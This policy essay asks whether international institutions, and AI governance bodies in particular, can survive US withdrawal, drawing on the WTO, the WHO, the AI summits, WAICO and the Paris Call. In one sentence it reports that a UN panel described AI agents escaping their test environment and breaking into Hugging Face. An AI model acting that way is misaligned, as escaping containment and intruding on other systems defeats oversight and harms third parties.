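John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a major war can dominate other states, withdraw from their affairs, or build an order that they accept willingly. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither bully nor abandon them, which it does by accepting rules and joint decisions that limit its power. This is in the leader's interest because, although it gets less at first than it could take by force, the rules should still favour it when it is weaker.

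Ikenberry used this argument in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* to explain why American alliances hadn't declined after the Soviet threat disappeared, although realists had expected them to. NATO had 16 members when the Soviet Union collapsed and has 32 now. But the United States stayed in NATO throughout, so NATO's survival shows that an alliance can outlast its enemy without showing whether it can survive its leader's withdrawal.

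Realists reply that institutions reflect power and change with it. John Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that great powers create institutions to serve their own interests and that these have little influence of their own. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argued that people who want to restore the "liberal order" are in effect asking for American primacy to continue.

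The two sides expect much the same outcome while the leading state stays, because an order that suits that state can look identical to one that binds it. Ikenberry's argument is weaker if the leading state can leave easily. The US Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from it and 65 other bodies in a single memorandum. Other governments now have good reason to doubt that US membership in an AI body would bind a later president.

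### Economic cooperation after 1971

When the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, the rules that depended most directly on it broke down quickly. Ten leading economies agreed on new fixed exchange rates that December but had abandoned them by March 1973.

Cooperation in other areas continued. Governments amended the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to allow floating currencies. The IMF had lost its main job, overseeing fixed rates, but became more important as a lender to countries in crisis, such as Mexico in 1982. After a German bank failed in 1974 and left foreign banks with losses, central bankers set up a committee in Basel to coordinate bank supervision. In 1988 the committee agreed on how much capital banks should hold. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let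 its oil prices rise to world levels.

The volume of world trade fell by about a quarter in the three years after 1929. It fell by much less in the recession of 1975 and soon recovered. In Krasner's terms, governments replaced the monetary rules but kept most of the principles behind them, including open payments and a duty to consult.

This fits Keohane's theory better than Kindleberger's, but it is a weak test. The United States dropped one expensive promise and took part in everything that followed. Susan Strange argued in 1987 that America's lost hegemony was a myth, because the country still led in finance, technology and military protection, and the dollar was still the world's main currency. The 1970s therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a leading state leaves altogether.

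### A trade court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a harder test. When it replaced the earlier trade agreement in 1995, it introduced something close to a court. A losing government could no longer block a ruling by itself, but it could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom heard each case. Member states appoint these judges by consensus, so any one state can block an appointment.

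American officials complained that judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body missed deadlines, treated their own past rulings as precedent, and made it too hard to put duties on unfairly cheap imports. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, although about 130 members had asked to fill the vacancies.

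A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to a court that has no judges, so the ruling never takes effect. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over Indonesian limits on nickel exports. The United States did it in January 2023, after panels found that its steel and aluminium tariffs broke the rules. Losing governments therefore have roughly the same veto over rulings they had before 1995.

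In April 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute. They agreed to send appeals in disputes between them to arbitrators, under a clause of the WTO treaty that already allowed arbitration. Japan, Britain and Malaysia joined later, and the members now account for more than half of world trade. By mid-2025 the arbitrators had decided only two appeals, one about Colombian duties on frozen chips and the other about Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The EU largely won both. The number may be low because members accept rulings they can't escape by appealing, so it isn't necessarily a sign of failure. But the arrangement can't bind the United States, India and Indonesia, which have stayed out.

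Governments also used the wider system much less, filing about 24 complaints a year up to 2019 but fewer than ten a year from 2020 to 2024. The pandemic probably accounts for part of the drop. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against countries that block a ruling by appealing. That power is effective for an economy of the EU's size but would be much less useful to a smaller one such as Colombia's.

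The WTO's rules have lasted better than its court. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on nearly all its trading partners, far above the limits it had promised in the WTO. China and Canada retaliated, but most governments bargained with Washington and left their tariffs on one another's goods unchanged. That year the WTO estimated that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods still took place on its basic terms, down from around 80 per cent.

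This outcome is much better than what followed the American tariff of 1930. It suggests that other countries follow trade rules largely because they benefit from them, as institutionalists would expect. But the realists are right about the court, which could not survive its strongest member's opposition. An AI agreement whose members had to appoint inspectors by consensus would have the same weakness.

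### How international organisations die

International organisations end more often than people tend to assume. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. States often founded a new organisation instead of reforming an old one, and organisations with large, varied memberships tended to last longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later *What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data up to 2016, found that outside shocks were a leading cause of death.

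Hylke Dijkstra and Maria Debre studied a sample of more than 70 organisations that existed between 1815 and 2015 to learn which features help an organisation survive such pressure. They found that organisations with larger staffs lasted longer, while treaty clauses making an organisation more flexible had no clear effect. A large staff can look for new funders and new work, as the IMF's did in the 1970s. But states also give large staffs to the organisations they most want to keep, so staff size may partly reflect state support.

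Major organisations die less often, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 cases since 1815. Sometimes the members thought a replacement was worth the expense, or disregarded what they had already invested in the old organisation. The best-known example is the League of Nations, which the United States never joined. Its members closed it in 1946 after founding the United Nations.

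*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which uses data up to 2014, is the most relevant study. An organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. However, the departure of a region's dominant state is associated with the organisation's survival, and many such states return, often after reforms. This counts against the idea that an institution depends on its strongest member. It could also mean that powerful states mostly leave robust organisations, which they expect to still exist if they want to rejoin.

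Counts of dead organisations understate how often institutions fail, because an organisation can survive after it has stopped being useful. The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organisations were working properly, and that many of the rest were "zombies", which still existed but did very little.

These results are not very encouraging for AI. Most AI bodies are new and have small staffs, and governments have kept founding more. But their survival may depend less on whether the United States stays than on whether other members follow if it leaves.

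### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, and that July his administration announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The largest round of withdrawals came on 7 January 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the president told government departments to stop participating in and funding 31 UN entities and 35 other organisations.

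The list of organisations the United States was leaving ranged from the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to the International Cotton Advisory Committee. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the government said these bodies were redundant, badly run, ineffective or opposed to American interests. It was still reviewing others. The list left out the WTO, the IMF and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the United States was withdrawing selectively and still supported some institutions.

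The United States was the WHO's largest funder, providing about 15 per cent of its money, before it withdrew. The remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had planned, and raised their own compulsory contributions by 20 per cent. The WHO prepared to cut nearly a quarter of its staff, but it went on tracking outbreaks and recommending strains for flu vaccines. Argentina was the only other country to announce that it was leaving.

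The climate talks also continued. Nearly 200 governments met in Brazil in November 2025 without an official American delegation and adopted a joint text, but it contained no plan to phase out fossil fuels. No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The talks had also produced weak texts when the United States took part, so it is hard to blame the weakness of this one on the American absence.

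The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third departure takes effect at the end of this month. UNESCO lost about a quarter of its budget the first time but kept operating. In 2021, during the second absence, its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The recommendation placed no obligation on American companies, which were already among the leaders in AI.

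So far, the American departures seem to have reduced institutions' budgets rather than ended the institutions, which favours the institutionalists. But it is still early, and hegemonic stability theorists would expect institutions to keep working for some years after the leading state withdraws. Members that have agreed to cover one shortfall may also refuse to cover the next.

### Leaving and obstructing

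A leading state can do more damage to an institution by staying than by leaving. The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, in January 2017. The other eleven suspended 22 provisions, most of which the United States had wanted, and brought the rest into force at the end of 2018. Britain joined in 2024. The United States stayed in the WTO, where the other members could not appoint appeals judges without US consent.

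A leading state can also obstruct an agreement by threatening the countries that support it. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, were due to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States had no veto, but it threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A voting rule that prevents a veto therefore only partly protects an agreement from a state with this much leverage.

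This distinction matters for AI because the United States hasn't simply withdrawn. It is offering other countries a different kind of cooperation, based on access to American technology. In June 2026 the State Department's Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains. He urged governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity instead of something to restrict, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the UN Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any global system to control AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

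### The AI summits and the UN

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration, including the United States and China. The United States signed the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024 but China did not, and in Paris in February 2025 China signed but the United States did not. Both endorsed the declaration from New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments and organisations. All these declarations were voluntary. The summits also moved from a fairly narrow discussion of dangerous models towards investment and access, and wider agreement was probably easier because these subjects were less contentious.

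The most concrete result was a promise made in Seoul by 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, to publish safety plans and hold back models whose risks they could not control. Each company sets its own risk limit.

The UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess evidence but don't recommend particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all UN members together once a year, starting in Geneva in July 2026. The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Because the assembly decides by majority, US opposition couldn't stop the panel.

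The panel has already been useful. In September it published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) connects this to a surge of interest at the UN, where 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in September's general debate, compared with five speakers four years earlier.

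The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of highly capable AI on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it couldn't enforce an AI agreement against either country.

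China appears more willing to accept a UN role. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China gives up little by taking this position now, because nobody at the UN is proposing a specific limit on Chinese developers.

### China's organisation and the Paris Call

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The members include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but not the United States. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no inspections or penalties.

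UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, although China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Kindleberger wanted a leading state to pay for things that others need, and this is a small example. The offer may win China support in future negotiations, but it doesn't restrain anyone's frontier models.

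A different group of governments wants firmer rules. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and other countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports 21 countries and the European Commission among the call's supporters. Some of these supporters also belong to other groups. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica.

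The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined by the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised to develop a common method for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, and to support independent testing "where appropriate".

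The signatories also committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early-warning systems. They saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements but left open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration sets no deadlines, shared risk limits or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

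Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's call to action focused on funding for AI in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give these countries a basic level of computing power.

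| Forum | Members | Main commitments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits, 2023–2026** | 28 countries and the EU at the first, and more than 80 signatories at the fourth | Voluntary declarations and company safety plans | Did not sign in 2025 | Did not sign in 2024 |
| **UN panel and dialogue** | 40 experts, and all UN members | Scientific reports and a yearly meeting | Voted against the panel's members | Supports them |
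| **WAICO** | 29 founding countries | Cooperation on AI | Not a member | Founder and host |
| **Call for Control** | 21 countries and the European Commission | A request for mandatory testing and a possible new institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| **Paris Call** | Nine governments by 10 November, and about ten companies | Shared evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms and work on incident reporting | Took part but did not sign | Did not sign |
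| **Guterres's appeal** | Addressed to all UN members | A framework within a year | Opposes global regulation | Wants the UN to be the main channel |

None of these forums can inspect a developer or punish a government.

### What they can do without Washington and Beijing

Companies can join some of these forums even if their governments don't. Two of the three leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call. A government that refuses to sign might still benefit from the companies' promises about testing and shutdowns. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and company signatures don't reassure the Chinese government about what the US government or its armed forces might be building.

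The forums can also produce knowledge and prepare rules for later. If governments agree now on how to classify an incident or compare test results, they will have rules to offer the United States and China if either changes its mind. The remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership suspended, rather than deleted, the provisions that the United States had wanted, which made it easier for the country to return. It hasn't returned, however, and rules written in its absence may suit it less.

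A monitoring system can work before the most important states have fully joined. The United States and China signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests but never ratified it, and it has never taken effect. The organisation preparing for it nevertheless runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. This was possible partly because the United States pays more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, and partly because shock waves cross borders, so stations can detect a test without the testing state's permission. An AI body could similarly monitor data centres from outside using satellite images, but it would need cooperation from developers or their governments to learn what happens inside.
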